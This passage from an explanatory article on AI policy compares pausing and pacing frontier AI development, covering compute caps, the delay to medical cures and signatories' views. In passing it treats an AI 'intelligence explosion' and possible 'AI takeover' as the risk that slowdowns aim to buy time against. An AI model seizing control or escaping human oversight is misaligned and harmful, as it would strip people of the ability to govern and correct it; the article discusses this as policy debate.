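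The same proposal could soften the effect on medicine. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, so biologists and hospitals could use existing models much more while they waited for better ones. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

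Amodei has also faced opposition from people who want no slowdown. *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026), published in *Time* on September 28, argues against one. The blogger wolajacy also opposes a pause, and differs from Grace mainly over whether people would ever restart AI development after one. Expecting great cures doesn't clearly favor either side. The more valuable AI is, the worse it would be to lose it forever, but the harder it is to believe that nobody would try again.

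### Pausing and pacing

Some of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different policies. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pausing from pacing. A pause halts AI development and resumes it later, in what he thinks would be a worse position, while pacing means choosing how fast AI advances. He favors pacing but says nobody knows what it would involve in practice. As a result, opponents of pacing attack policies that its supporters don't want, and its supporters promise benefits that it might not bring.

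Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who signed the July statement, says in a comment quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown during which progress would still be much faster than it is today.

Even pacing AI progress could delay cures. Suppose AI would otherwise make as much progress in the next year as it would in ten years at today's rate, and pacing spread that progress over two years. AI would still be improving five times as fast as it does now, but everything that came afterwards would arrive a year late. Few patients would notice the delay, because medicine would be advancing faster than ever before.

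A one-year halt followed by a year at full speed would bring AI to the same point on the same date as two years of pacing at half speed. If the cures depended only on that date, both policies would lead to the same number of deaths. Pacing would let safety researchers study better models as they appeared, and doctors could use those models in the second half of the first year, when a halt would still have left them with the old ones. But other countries could more easily see that a halt was happening, which matters to Lifland because he hopes to persuade China to join.
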